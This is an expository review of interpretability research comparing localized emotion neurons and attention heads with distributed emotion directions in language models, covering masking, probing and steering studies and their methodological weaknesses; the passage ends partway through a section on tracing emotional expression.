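# Localized emotion neurons and attention heads versus distributed emotion directions in language models

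## Neurons, heads and directions, and three meanings of "localized"

A large language model is a neural network that writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). These models can name the emotion in a message and answer in an angry or cheerful tone when a user asks for one. Researchers have looked for the internal mechanisms behind these abilities and have arrived at two accounts. In one, a small number of internal units carry emotion, and switching those units off weakens it. In the other, emotion is a pattern across many units, and a simple measurement can detect it through most of the model's depth. The accounts disagree about how these functions are organized inside the model, not about whether it feels anything, which these experiments could not settle.

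Some of the disagreement comes from the word "localized", which is used to make at least three different claims. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything earlier layers have added. All the processing happens in the layers, each of which takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

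A layer has two sublayers, attention and feed-forward. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, write the two updates like this:

$$\tilde{x}_l = x_l + \mathrm{MHA}^{(l)}(\mathrm{Norm}_1^{(l)}(x_l))$$

$$x_{l+1} = \tilde{x}_l + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\mathrm{Norm}_2^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_l))$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $l$, with one vector of $d$ numbers for every token. Norm rescales those vectors to a standard size. MHA (multi-head attention) is the attention sublayer, $\tilde{x}_l$ is the stream halfway through the layer, MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the feed-forward sublayer, and $x_{l+1}$ is what the next layer receives. The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it.

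The attention sublayer consists of attention heads, and a head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. Leaving out the rescaling, its output at position $i$ is

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the matrix $W_V$ selects what to take from there, and $W_O$ determines how the result enters the stream at position $i$. If a user writes "My landlord changed the locks while I was at work", a head can carry something about the lockout forward to the point where the reply begins. Heads in one layer run in parallel without consulting each other, and their outputs simply add up.

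The feed-forward sublayer works on one token position at a time. Its units are the neurons, and its output is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(v) = \sum_j g_j\, w_j$$

The vector $v$ is the rescaled stream at that position. The number $g_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, which depends on $v$. The vector $w_j$ is the neuron's write vector, which is fixed after training. So a neuron always adds the same vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. If a neuron's write vector points in the direction in which angry replies differ from other replies, the neuron makes the stream "angrier" whenever it is strongly active.

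Write vectors have to overlap because the model has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions. A feed-forward sublayer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. The individual coordinates of the stream have no special standing, since rotating the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Individual neurons do have special standing, because the network computes each neuron's activation separately. This is why people who study the residual stream look for directions in it, while people who study feed-forward sublayers look at single neurons.

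### Directions, and how to test them

An emotion direction, or emotion vector, is a vector along which activations for one emotion differ from activations for the others. Researchers usually compute it by running the model on many texts for each emotion, averaging the residual stream for each emotion, and subtracting the average across all emotions. The fear direction, for example, points from the average activation for emotional texts toward the average for fearful ones. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built such vectors for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Each layer can have its own vector for the same emotion.

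The projection score measures how far an activation $x$ extends along the direction $v_e$. If $v_e$ has length one, the score is the dot product $s = x \cdot v_e$. If the stream scores 7 on the anger direction just before an indignant reply about the locks and 2 before a neutral one, there is more anger in the first case by this measure.

Because the stream is a sum, its projection score is a sum too. At a given token position on entering layer $L$, and leaving constant bias terms aside,

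$$x_L \cdot v_e = x_0 \cdot v_e + \sum_{\text{heads}} h \cdot v_e + \sum_{\text{neurons}} g_j\,(w_j \cdot v_e)$$

where $x_0$ is the token's initial vector and the sums run over every head and neuron in the layers before $L$. I.e., the score splits exactly into one contribution per component. Neurons and directions are therefore not rival kinds of thing. Someone who has found an emotion direction has not yet learned whether ten components or ten thousand produce it, and someone who has found ten emotion neurons may well have found the ten largest terms in this sum. One caution is that the sum counts direct contributions only. A neuron in layer 5 can also change what the neurons in layer 20 do, and that effect appears under their names.

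A probe is a simple classifier, or a projection, that reads an emotion from activations. For example, a probe might take the stream at the end of the landlord message and return "anger". A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not whether the model uses it, so researchers also intervene.

Ablation sets a component's output to zero, or to its average value, and looks for what the model loses: with forty neurons at zero, a model under instruction to reply angrily might produce a calm reply instead. Enhancement goes the other way and adds an emotion-typical signal to chosen neurons or heads. One removes the instruction, gives the same forty neurons the extra activation that they usually show in angry replies, and checks whether anger comes back. Steering skips the components and adds the direction itself to the stream,

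$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, v_e$$

so that, with $v_e$ the fear direction and $\alpha$ large enough, a question about holiday plans gets a frightened answer. Steering strengths are hard to compare between papers. Wang and colleagues scale $\alpha$ by the root mean square of the activation's entries, and Sofroniew and colleagues give strength as a fraction of the stream's average length. For a stream of $d$ dimensions the two units differ by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, which for a large model is considerable.

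### Recognition and expression

Recognition means naming the emotion in a text, and expression means producing text with an emotional tone. *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested recognition by having the model read a dialogue and output one of six emotion labels. Wang and colleagues tested expression by giving the model instructions such as to always reply in anger, and they rated the style of the reply, not its content. In one of their example prompts, the model is told to reply angrily to a user whose team meeting went well, so the emotion in the reply deliberately differs from the one that fits the event.

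Wang and colleagues criticize earlier studies of emotion inside language models for looking only at recognition. This does limit what one can conclude, because a neuron that the model needs to label disgust may do nothing when the model writes a disgusted sentence. There is some evidence that models separate recognizing an emotion from expressing one. When Sofroniew and colleagues chose messages whose emotion differed from that of a suitable reply, projection scores at the end of the message were almost uncorrelated with scores at the start of the reply (r = 0.11).

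Emotion recognition may involve more than one ability. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) divides it into affect reception and emotion categorization, roughly whether a text is emotional and which emotion it expresses. The paper also argues that earlier stimuli had a keyword confound. If the fearful texts contain the word "terrified", a component that responds to them may be responding to that word rather than to fear.

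### Three questions in one word

When someone calls emotion "localized" in a model, they could be answering any of these questions:

- How few components write the emotion signal?
- How many layers do those components lie in?
- How many later processes does the signal affect?

An emotion can be localized in one sense and distributed in another. Suppose a model has 30 layers with 10,000 neurons each, and two neurons in every layer write fear while no other component does. Fear is then highly localized by a count of components, since only 60 of 300,000 neurons (one in 5,000) write it, but it is not localized by layer, since every layer contains two of them. Someone who ablated whole layers one at a time would remove only two of the 60 neurons each time, might see little change, and could reasonably report that fear is distributed.

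A signal from a single neuron can have a very broad effect. If one neuron in layer 3 wrote the entire fear signal, its vector would stay in the stream, where all the heads and neurons of the remaining 27 layers could take it as input. If many of them did, the signal might change which earlier tokens the heads draw on, what the model infers about the situation, and which words it picks. Conversely, thousands of neurons in every layer could each add a little to the fear direction, and only the last step, from the stream to the next word, might use it. The model would then choose fearful words but otherwise process the text as usual.

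The single-neuron case also shows a trap in reading probe results. A probe would detect fear at every layer from the fourth upward, though only one neuron ever wrote it. So the finding that an emotion is readable at most layers does not show that many components produce it. (Nor does persistence come free. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, compared two open models and found the clearest pleasant–unpleasant axis in the earlier layers of one and in the later layers of the other.)

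The terms used in the literature do not match the three questions. Wang and colleagues describe "global emotion circuits", where "global" means that the circuit extends through all the layers, although it has only a few neurons and heads in each sublayer. Sofroniew and colleagues call their emotion vectors "local" because the vectors follow the emotion relevant to the current phrase rather than a character's mood over a whole conversation. "Local" here refers to token position, not to the number of components involved.

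### The sentiment neuron

The idea of an emotion neuron in a language model comes from a recurrent network rather than a transformer. A recurrent network reads a text one step at a time and carries a fixed-size set of numbers forward as its memory. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained one on 82 million Amazon product reviews. It had a single layer of 4,096 units and read one byte (roughly one character) per step. Its only training task was to predict the next byte, and it received no sentiment labels.

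The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to the network's memory at the end of each review to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier did well while putting weight on surprisingly few units, one of which tracked sentiment by itself. A simple threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held nearly everything the network kept about sentiment, and OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), repeated the claim. A later version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* added a second trained network, whose best single unit reached 92.42%, so the result was not limited to one training run.

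They also tested expression by fixing the unit's value throughout generation. The network wrote favourable reviews with the unit at 1 and complaints with it at −1. The control was imperfect, since the negative samples include phrases such as "Great little item", and they reported sample texts but no success rate. Still, overwriting one number in the running network changed the tone of whole reviews.

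Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, went back to the classification result. They used the released network and trained the classifier three times: on all units, on all units except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset | All units | Sentiment neuron deleted | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
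| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film review sentences) | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Deleting the famous unit never lowered accuracy by more than 0.66 percentage points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. The right-hand column shows that the unit alone does about three points worse than the full set on three of the four datasets. The gap is smallest on IMDB, the dataset used in the original comparison between one unit and all units.

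Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 100 units at random, a thousand times, and trained a classifier on each draw. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron. A random draw of 100 from 4,096 units includes that neuron only about one time in forty, so its presence cannot explain the result. I think it is still remarkable that a single unit comes close to a hundred, but this does not show that only the sentiment neuron holds the information. If adding the other 4,095 units barely improves a classifier, they hold little that the neuron lacks, but they can still hold the same information, and evidently they do. The classifier's preference for few units is consistent with this, because it was trained with an L1 penalty on the size of the weights, which tends to choose one of several overlapping inputs and drop the rest.

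In their re-analysis, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron only from the classifier's inputs, so it was still active while the network read each review. In a recurrent network, each unit's value at one step affects the other units at the next, so some of the sentiment information in the remaining units could have come from the sentiment neuron itself. Ablating the neuron in the running network would have addressed this, but they did not try it. They also did not revisit the generation experiment. Their result therefore weakens the claim that one unit holds nearly all the sentiment information, but not the claim that one unit can change the tone of what the network writes.

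They also found that the network's final memory depends heavily on the last words it read. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of each test sentence from the Stanford set cut the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, which is close to chance. A classifier that averaged the memory over the whole sentence stayed at 89.13%. This agrees with a remark by Radford and colleagues that the unit gives a running estimate of local sentiment.

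Work on transformers adopted the name but applied it to something different. Lee and colleagues present their emotion neurons as an extension of the sentiment neuron, and *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) traces the concept to the same origin but defines it as a set of neurons that respond selectively to specific emotions. The 2017 unit was a memory cell whose value lay on a single scale from bad to good, and it was part of the running state that the rest of the network used at every step. A transformer neuron holds no such state. It adds its write vector to the residual stream at one position, and any lasting information is held in the stream. The nearest counterpart of the sentiment neuron in a transformer may well be a direction in the residual stream.

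## Picking out emotion-selective neurons and switching them off

Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Researchers need a rule for deciding which of these are emotion neurons, and the number they find depends on the rule. Lee and colleagues used a rule that always returns 1% of the neurons. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, used one that returned 75% for another version of the same model. Neither count shows whether the model uses the neurons, so Lee and colleagues also switched off the ones they had selected.

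### Selection by entropy

Lee and colleagues adapted their rule from earlier work on neurons that respond to one human language. They ran the model on dialogues with one of six emotion labels (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise) and counted how often each neuron was active, meaning that its value was above zero. If neuron $u$ was active $f_{u,e}$ times over the $T_e$ tokens of emotion $e$, then

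$$P_{u,e} = \frac{f_{u,e}}{T_e}, \qquad \hat{P}_{u,e} = \frac{P_{u,e}}{\sum_{e'} P_{u,e'}}, \qquad H_u = -\sum_e \hat{P}_{u,e} \log \hat{P}_{u,e}$$

$P_{u,e}$ is the probability that neuron $u$ activates for emotion $e$, and $\hat{P}_{u,e}$ is that emotion's share of the neuron's activity. The entropy $H_u$ measures how evenly the activity is spread over the six emotions. It is zero if the neuron fires for only one emotion and $\log 6$, its maximum, if it fires equally often for all six. Lee and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

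The middle step, normalization, discards how active the neuron is overall. Suppose one neuron is active on 0.4% of angry tokens and 0.1% of the tokens for each other emotion, while a second is active on 60% and 40%. Anger's share is 44% for the first neuron and 23% for the second, so the rule ranks the first higher. But the second neuron's activation probability differs by 20 percentage points between anger and the other emotions, compared with 0.3 points for the first. Lee and colleagues mention no minimum level of activity, so their selection may include many neurons that are almost never active, and switching off a neuron has no effect when it is already inactive.

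In Llama 3.1 8B, 1,882 neurons are listed for anger, 1,629 for fear, 1,598 for disgust, 1,570 for sadness, 1,320 for happiness and 1,070 for surprise. The total of 9,069 is about twice the number of neurons selected (1% of the model's neurons), so the average selected neuron must be on about two lists. The anger and disgust lists overlap by 48%, while happiness overlaps with either of them by only 4–8%. In Llama 3.1 70B, sadness has the most neurons (8,314) and surprise again has the fewest (4,976), and most of the overlaps are smaller than in the 8B model.

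The totals don't measure how much of the model deals with emotion, because the rule would still select 1% of the neurons if the emotion labels were shuffled at random. The distribution of the selected neurons across layers is more informative. In the 8B model, there are few in the early layers, many in the middle and fewer after that, with a slight rise at the end. In the 70B model, they are common from the earliest layers and become less common toward the last.

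### The dialogues

Lee and colleagues wanted texts with exactly one emotion each, which are hard to find in real conversations, so they generated them. They started with 315 topics and had GPT-4o suggest related ones until they had 5,040. They then had Gemini 1.5 Flash write ten two-person dialogues per topic for each emotion, 302,400 in total, with instructions to convey the emotion vividly throughout. Three language models independently labelled the dialogues, and the researchers dropped 8,685 on which too few labels agreed. They used 95% of the remaining 293,715 to find neurons and 5% to test recognition.

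The counts per emotion do not quite fit this account. Ten dialogues on each of 5,040 topics make 50,400 per emotion, and filtering can only lower that number. Yet the final dataset has 55,054 happy dialogues, 51,549 sad ones and 38,709 surprised ones. Some dialogues must have changed labels, and many of the happy ones probably began as surprise. This matters for any result that depends on telling happiness and surprise apart.

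Vivid synthetic dialogues also tend to name their emotions, so a neuron with low entropy for disgust may only be responding to the word "disgusting". *Whether, Not Which* warns about this keyword confound, and the masking results cannot rule it out because the test dialogues come from the same generator.

### What masking did to recognition

In the 8B model, masking the disgust neurons, which make up only about 0.35% of the model's feed-forward neurons, lowered accuracy on disgust dialogues from 96.11% to 37.22%. But masking the happiness neurons left accuracy on happiness almost unchanged, and masking the anger neurons raised accuracy on anger slightly. In the 70B model, masking the surprise neurons lowered accuracy on surprise from 93.17% to 73.83%, while masking the disgust neurons had almost no effect.

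The same selection rule finds disgust neurons that matter a great deal in one model and hardly at all in a larger model from the same family. Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons take over when the selected ones are missing. That could be right, but a simpler explanation is that the rule selects neurons for low entropy, and such neurons sometimes activate too weakly to matter. The anger list also contains many of the disgust neurons, so masking it might make the model less likely to answer "disgust" and therefore more likely to label angry dialogues correctly.

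Lee and colleagues don't report masking the same number of randomly chosen neurons, a control that would help to choose between these readings. Random masks might also lower accuracy on disgust by damaging the model in general. The paper does show how each emotion's mask affects the other five emotions, which is a partial substitute. General damage is unlikely to lower accuracy on one emotion by 59 points and spare the rest, but drops of about 2%, as for fear in the 70B model, are much harder to interpret without a random baseline.

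Another weakness of measuring accuracy on a forced choice among six labels is that it can drop for different reasons. Masking disgust neurons may leave the model unable to tell disgust from anger, or it may only make the model less likely to output the word "disgust." The errors fit both explanations. After masking, the model mostly labeled disgust dialogues as anger and surprise dialogues as happiness, and masking surprise neurons slightly improved accuracy on happiness. The model still rarely confused pleasant emotions with unpleasant ones, so the masks seem to have affected what *Whether, Not Which* calls emotion categorization, the decision about which emotion a text expresses.

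Lee and colleagues also varied how many neurons they masked in the 70B model, and in which layers. As they increased the masked share from 1% to 5%, the loss for anger grew from about 2% to 4–5%. For surprise, the first 1% caused nearly all of the damage, and masking more added only a point or two. When they masked surprise neurons in one range of layers at a time, accuracy on surprise fell by 4.15% for the bottom layers and 10.46% for the middle layers, compared with 20.75% for all layers together. These appear to be relative losses, since the drop from 93.17% to 73.83% is 19.3 percentage points, or about 20.8% of the starting value. In percentage points, the three losses are roughly 4, 10 and 19. No single range accounts for the whole effect, so the surprise neurons, though few, are spread widely across the layers.

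For disgust in the 70B model, masking only the top layers lowered performance by 1.63%, masking the bottom layers sometimes improved it, and masking all layers made almost no difference. Because effects can cancel like this, it is risky to identify a key layer range for an emotion from one partial mask.

### Why 1% and 75% are compatible

Reichman and colleagues used ML-AURA, a method other researchers had developed to find neurons that respond to toxic text. For each sentence, the method records a neuron's highest activation on any token. It then measures how well this value separates sentences with a given emotion from all other sentences, using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a random sentence with the emotion has a higher value than a random sentence without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Reichman and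 colleagues called a neuron selective if it scored above 0.9.

In Llama 3.1 8B (the base version, before training to follow instructions), an average of 75% of the neurons in each layer passed the selectivity test for the six emotions that Lee and colleagues also studied. The share was 98% for sadness, 97% for surprise and 48% for fear. It averaged 88% for envy, excitement and neutral text. The share of selective neurons varied little with depth. It was 76% in the first layer, peaked at 79% in layer 26 and was 76.3% in the last layer. These counts include the outputs of the attention sublayers, where 76.5% were selective, compared with 79% in the feed-forward sublayers. In the other models tested, more than half of the neurons in every layer were selective.

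This result is compatible with that of Lee and colleagues, who decided in advance to keep 1% of neurons. The 75% is a measurement, though it depends on the threshold, and a stricter cutoff such as 0.99 would have lowered it. Even if three quarters of all neurons distinguish emotions to some degree, one can still rank them and keep the top 1%.

The two scores can also differ sharply for the same neuron, because entropy depends on how often a neuron is active, not how strongly. A neuron might be active on 30% of tokens whatever the emotion, but have a highest value of around 5 in sad sentences and around 3 in all others. Its entropy would be the maximum possible, so Lee and colleagues would discard it, while ML-AURA would score it as nearly perfect for sadness.

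Much of the 75% could come from emotional vocabulary. The sentences seem to come from a synthetic corpus of neutral sentences rewritten in several emotions. Reichman and colleagues do not name the corpus where they report the neuron count, but the nine categories match. Because ML-AURA takes the maximum over tokens, one word or exclamation mark can determine a neuron's score for the whole sentence. The similar share of selective neurons across layers also suggests that vocabulary matters. The model has done little processing of a sentence's meaning by the first layer, so if 76% of units already separate the emotions there, they probably do so from individual words and punctuation. Sentence length could also contribute. If the sad rewrites were longer than the others, neurons of every kind would tend to have higher maxima on them.

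Reichman and colleagues report that the synthetic corpus has a relatively constrained vocabulary, with the second-lowest ratio of distinct words to total words among the datasets they compared. The ratio is weak evidence by itself, because it falls as texts get longer and these texts are long. In their defence, they point out that the emotional directions they extract align across datasets with very different styles, from headlines to German drama, but this argument concerns the directions rather than the neuron count. They did not test the vocabulary explanation directly by repeating the neuron count on sentences without emotion words.

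The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the method as described. Suppose the nine categories are equally large. Two emotions can both pass on the same neuron if they share the top places, since each then ranks above the other seven categories every time and above the other top emotion half the time, for a score of 7.5/8, or about 0.94. With three emotions at the top, the average score is at most 7/8, or 0.875, so at least one of them fails. Even if unusually low activations also counted as selective, a neuron could pass for at most four of the nine. The reported shares imply about seven of nine for the average neuron. Very unequal categories or a step missing from the description might explain the discrepancy. Until it is resolved, it is safest to conclude only that a large share of neurons respond differently to differently rewritten sentences, and to put little trust in the exact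 figure.

The paper's wording is also puzzling. After giving the figures, Reichman and colleagues write that "this reflects sparse specialization rather than weak separability". The sentence follows the 48% for fear and probably refers to it, but nearly half of all neurons is not sparse in any ordinary sense. Overall, they conclude that emotional information is spread broadly and redundantly through the network, and they describe the emotional directions they find the same way.

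In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) examined XLM-R, a multilingual text model, after fine-tuning it to label emotions, and measured how much each of 768 units varied. They saw a few sharp spikes for sadness and many moderate peaks for joy. Sadness was therefore the more concentrated emotion in this study, although it was the most widespread in the count by Reichman and colleagues. Many differences between the studies might explain this. The 768 units are coordinates of the model's hidden state rather than feed-forward neurons, Singh and colleagues looked at a single layer, and the classifier was weak, scoring between 0.35 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They did not ablate anything, so the spikes show only selectivity. The results don't support calling one emotion sparse and another distributed across models in general.

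### Better controls in speech models

The most careful masking experiments so far use audio-language models, which take recorded speech as input and answer in text. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared four selection rules in three such models on three collections of emotional speech. They measured activity only on clips that the model had labelled correctly, then tested on other clips. All four rules start from the activation probability $P$ defined above:

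- *Activation probability* picks the neurons that are most often active for an emotion.
- *Entropy* is the score that Lee and colleagues used.
- *Mean difference* picks neurons whose $P$ for the emotion is furthest from their average over all emotions, in either direction.
- *Margin* gives each neuron to the emotion with the highest $P$ and scores it by the gap to the runner-up.

Mean difference and margin use absolute gaps, so they would rank the more active neuron in the earlier example (60% against 40%) above the nearly inactive one. For every rule and every emotion, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero. For comparison, they averaged results over five random masks of the same size, and they tested each emotion's mask on the other emotions. The model chose from a numbered list, and they reshuffled the numbers for every clip so that a preference for one number could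 not favour any emotion.

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the three speech collections. In each pair, the first number is for the emotion whose neurons were switched off, and the second is the effect of masks for other emotions.

| Model | Random | Activation probability | Entropy | Mean difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | +0.32 | −7.62 / −7.33 | +1.04 / +0.04 | −13.09 / +0.19 | −13.50 / +1.75 |
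| Kimi-Audio | −0.51 | +0.27 / −0.55 | −0.81 / −0.92 | −13.63 / −1.27 | −11.65 / +0.44 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −0.13 | −34.62 / −35.30 | −6.49 / −1.88 | −15.17 / −1.96 | −14.63 / +0.70 |

With a good rule for selecting neurons, masking one in 200 lowered accuracy on the target emotion by 12 to 15 points and barely changed accuracy on the others. This is a large drop, because the models labelled only 45–65% of clips correctly before masking. Masking the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

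The activation-probability column shows that neurons can look emotion-selective without the control with other emotions. In Audio Flamingo 3, masking the neurons most often active for an emotion lowered the score on that emotion by 34.62 points, the largest such drop in the table. But masking the neurons picked for other emotions lowered it by 35.30 points, so the neurons this method picks are important in general.

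In the entropy column, two of the three models show no emotion-specific loss and the third shows a modest one. These results can't be applied directly to Llama, which reads text, has different neurons and did lose 59 points on disgust. But they make Llama's missing effects for happiness and anger less informative, because a better selection rule than entropy might have found neurons that matter for those emotions. That would explain the missing effects without compensation.

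Zhao, Schuller and Sisman also amplified the selected neurons by multiplying their activations. They call this steering, although it is closer to enhancement as defined earlier. With the mean-difference and margin rules, accuracy on the target emotion rose by 2 to 3 points, and accuracy on other emotions fell by less than one point. Amplifying all the emotion neurons at once gave mixed results and sometimes lowered accuracy in Kimi-Audio, perhaps because neurons for different emotions push the model toward different answers. When they masked more than 0.5% of neurons, accuracy fell further on the target emotion, but also on the others.

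The neurons cluster in the first layer, layers 6–8 and layers 19–22 of these 28-layer models, with few in layers 15–18. Lee and colleagues found the peak in the middle layers of their 8B model, so the location also differs between these studies.

### Different neurons for different languages

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues examined whether the neurons stay the same when the language changes. They used the margin rule at 0.5% to select neurons in four models, separately for each of eight languages, including English, Mandarin, Amharic and Urdu. They kept four more languages (French, German, Persian and Russian) for testing only.

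For most pairs of languages, the neurons common to both sets make up less than 10% of the two sets combined, and the highest value is about 16%. This overlap is small but above the roughly 0.25% expected by chance. Singh and colleagues report a similar result for text, where about 15% of emotion-sensitive neurons were consistent across four languages.

Masking sets of neurons with so little in common can still do similar damage. The study scores a mask by its effect on the target emotion minus the average effect of masks for other emotions. In Kimi-Audio, the scores averaged over all twelve languages were −12.93 for neurons found with English data, −12.21 for Mandarin, −13.08 for Italian and −13.66 for Urdu. This weakens any claim to have found *the* emotion neurons of a model, because a small set can be enough to disrupt recognition without being the only one that would, and a researcher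 using different recordings will find a largely different set.

Zhao, Koehn and colleagues then tried to combine the evidence across languages. One method ranks neurons by their worst score in any language, which favours neurons that score well in all of them. Another ranks neurons by their average score across languages, minus a penalty for variation between languages. The table shows the results, again averaged over twelve languages.

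| Model | Off: English neurons | Off: ranked by worst language | Off: average with small penalty | Amplified: average with small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −5.83 | −9.72 | −9.92 | +4.45 |
| Kimi-Audio | −12.93 | −7.18 | −17.60 | +6.95 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −6.63 | −4.71 | −8.03 | +6.14 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −6.99 | +0.58 | −7.07 | +3.47 |

Switching off neurons has the largest effect when they are selected by averaging across languages with a small penalty for variation. Requiring agreement across languages works poorly in three of the four models, so a small core of universal neurons probably does not explain the results. With a strong penalty for variation, switching off the selected neurons has about the same effect as switching off random ones. The study estimates that between 30% and 59% of the emotion-related variation among top-ranked neurons is common to all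 the languages, and the rest is specific to a language or a recording. Language and recording effects cannot be separated in these data because each language comes from a single speech collection, some with actors and some with natural speech.

### Neurons for attributes instead of emotions

All these experiments sort neurons by emotion category. In the earlier *Language-specific representation of emotion-concept knowledge causally supports emotion inference*, Li, Su and colleagues (2024) sorted them by the properties that make up people's concepts of emotions. The language model they studied inferred 27 emotions from text, with accuracies from 68.04% for realization to 96.43% for gratitude. It did better on emotions about which human raters agreed more (r = 0.797).

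To find neurons, the researchers gave the model a prompt for each emotion, without any text sample, and recorded the activations. They measured how differently each neuron responded to the two emotions in every pair, then compared this pattern with how far apart people rate the same pairs on each of 14 attributes. For example, a neuron that responds similarly to joy and gratitude but differently to joy and grief has a pattern that resembles human ratings of pleasantness. The 2023 version of the paper reports that each attribute was significantly related to a subset of neurons, and that these subsets were spread over all layers. The neurons most closely related to different attributes overlapped comparatively little.

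Li and colleagues then manipulated the neurons tied to the attributes and concluded from the effects that knowledge of emotion concepts helps cause the model's inferences. If that is correct, a neuron that one method labels as a disgust neuron may be labeled by another as a neuron for an attribute such as unpleasantness. That would also explain why anger and disgust share so many neurons in the Llama models while happiness shares few with either. A selection rule that uses only emotion labels cannot detect this.

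### From choosing a label to writing in a tone

The speech experiments are good evidence that small sets of neurons contribute specifically to recognizing particular emotions. They include amplification and controls that mask random neurons or neurons selected for other emotions, and the results agree across several models. The evidence for text models is weaker because it rests on two large effects (disgust in one Llama model, surprise in the other) and a selection rule that performed poorly when others tested it against alternatives. Showing that neurons are selective, without masking them, is much less informative about whether they contribute to recognition, as the 75% figure illustrates.

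In every masking experiment by these groups, the model's output was a label or a choice from a list, so the results don't show whether masking affects the model's ability to express emotion. Without its disgust neurons, Llama 3.1 8B usually fails to label a disgusted dialogue correctly, but it might still write a disgusted reply on request, since the request would name the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between the two kinds of signal, which gives some reason to expect this difference.

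The selection procedure adds to the problem because Lee and colleagues and both audio teams chose neurons by their activity during a recognition task. They would have missed any neuron that becomes active only when the model composes an angry sentence. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman name expressive speech generation as an open question for their neurons. Settling the question for text would require masking the disgust neurons while the model writes under an instruction to sound disgusted, then having someone rate the tone of the replies without knowing which came from the masked model.

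## Tracing emotional expression to a few neurons and heads per layer

Wang and colleagues told Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, to reply with a particular emotion, and zeroed the neurons and attention heads to which they had traced that emotion. They measured the effect as a projection score inside the model but did not rate the replies. In the reverse experiment, they enhanced these components without telling the model to express the emotion. This time they did rate the replies, and almost all had the intended tone. This is good evidence that enhancing selected components can induce emotional writing, but much weaker evidence that the model needs those components to write emotionally.

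### The events and the replies

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write 20 neutral first-person scenarios in each of eight everyday domains, such as work, health, housing and travel. For each scenario, the model then wrote a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, with as little change in wording as possible and no explicit emotion words. In their template's example, someone hands in a weekly report, and the manager praises it, notes its milestones or wants it redone. The resulting dataset, called SEV (Scenario–Event with Valence), contains 8 × 20 × 3 = 480 event descriptions. Valence means how good or bad something is.

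They made a second set of 480 for testing and describe it as out-of-domain. But the same model wrote both sets by the same procedure, so the second is more like a fresh sample of the same kind of text.

Llama received each description six times, once for each of anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. A system message told it to always reply in that emotion, in at most two sentences. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the style of each reply matched the target emotion, and the researchers checked its judgments by hand. On the test set, 98.96% of the replies matched. The test was lenient because GPT-4o-mini was given the target emotion and answered only yes or no, so a reply that sounded both angry and disgusted could count as a success for either.

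### Directions from matched runs

Wang and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins, and kept only the runs that had produced the right tone. If $x_{n,e}$ is the stream at some layer for description $n$ under the instruction for emotion $e$, the direction is

$$v_e \;\propto\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(x_{n,e} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{e'} x_{n,e'}\Big)$$

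scaled to length one. Subtracting the average of the six runs removes what they have in common, such as the weekly report and the manager. The researchers computed one set of directions after each attention sublayer and another after each feed-forward sublayer. From layer 9 onward, the recorded states form visible clusters by emotion, and by layer 12 anger lies near disgust and sadness near fear.

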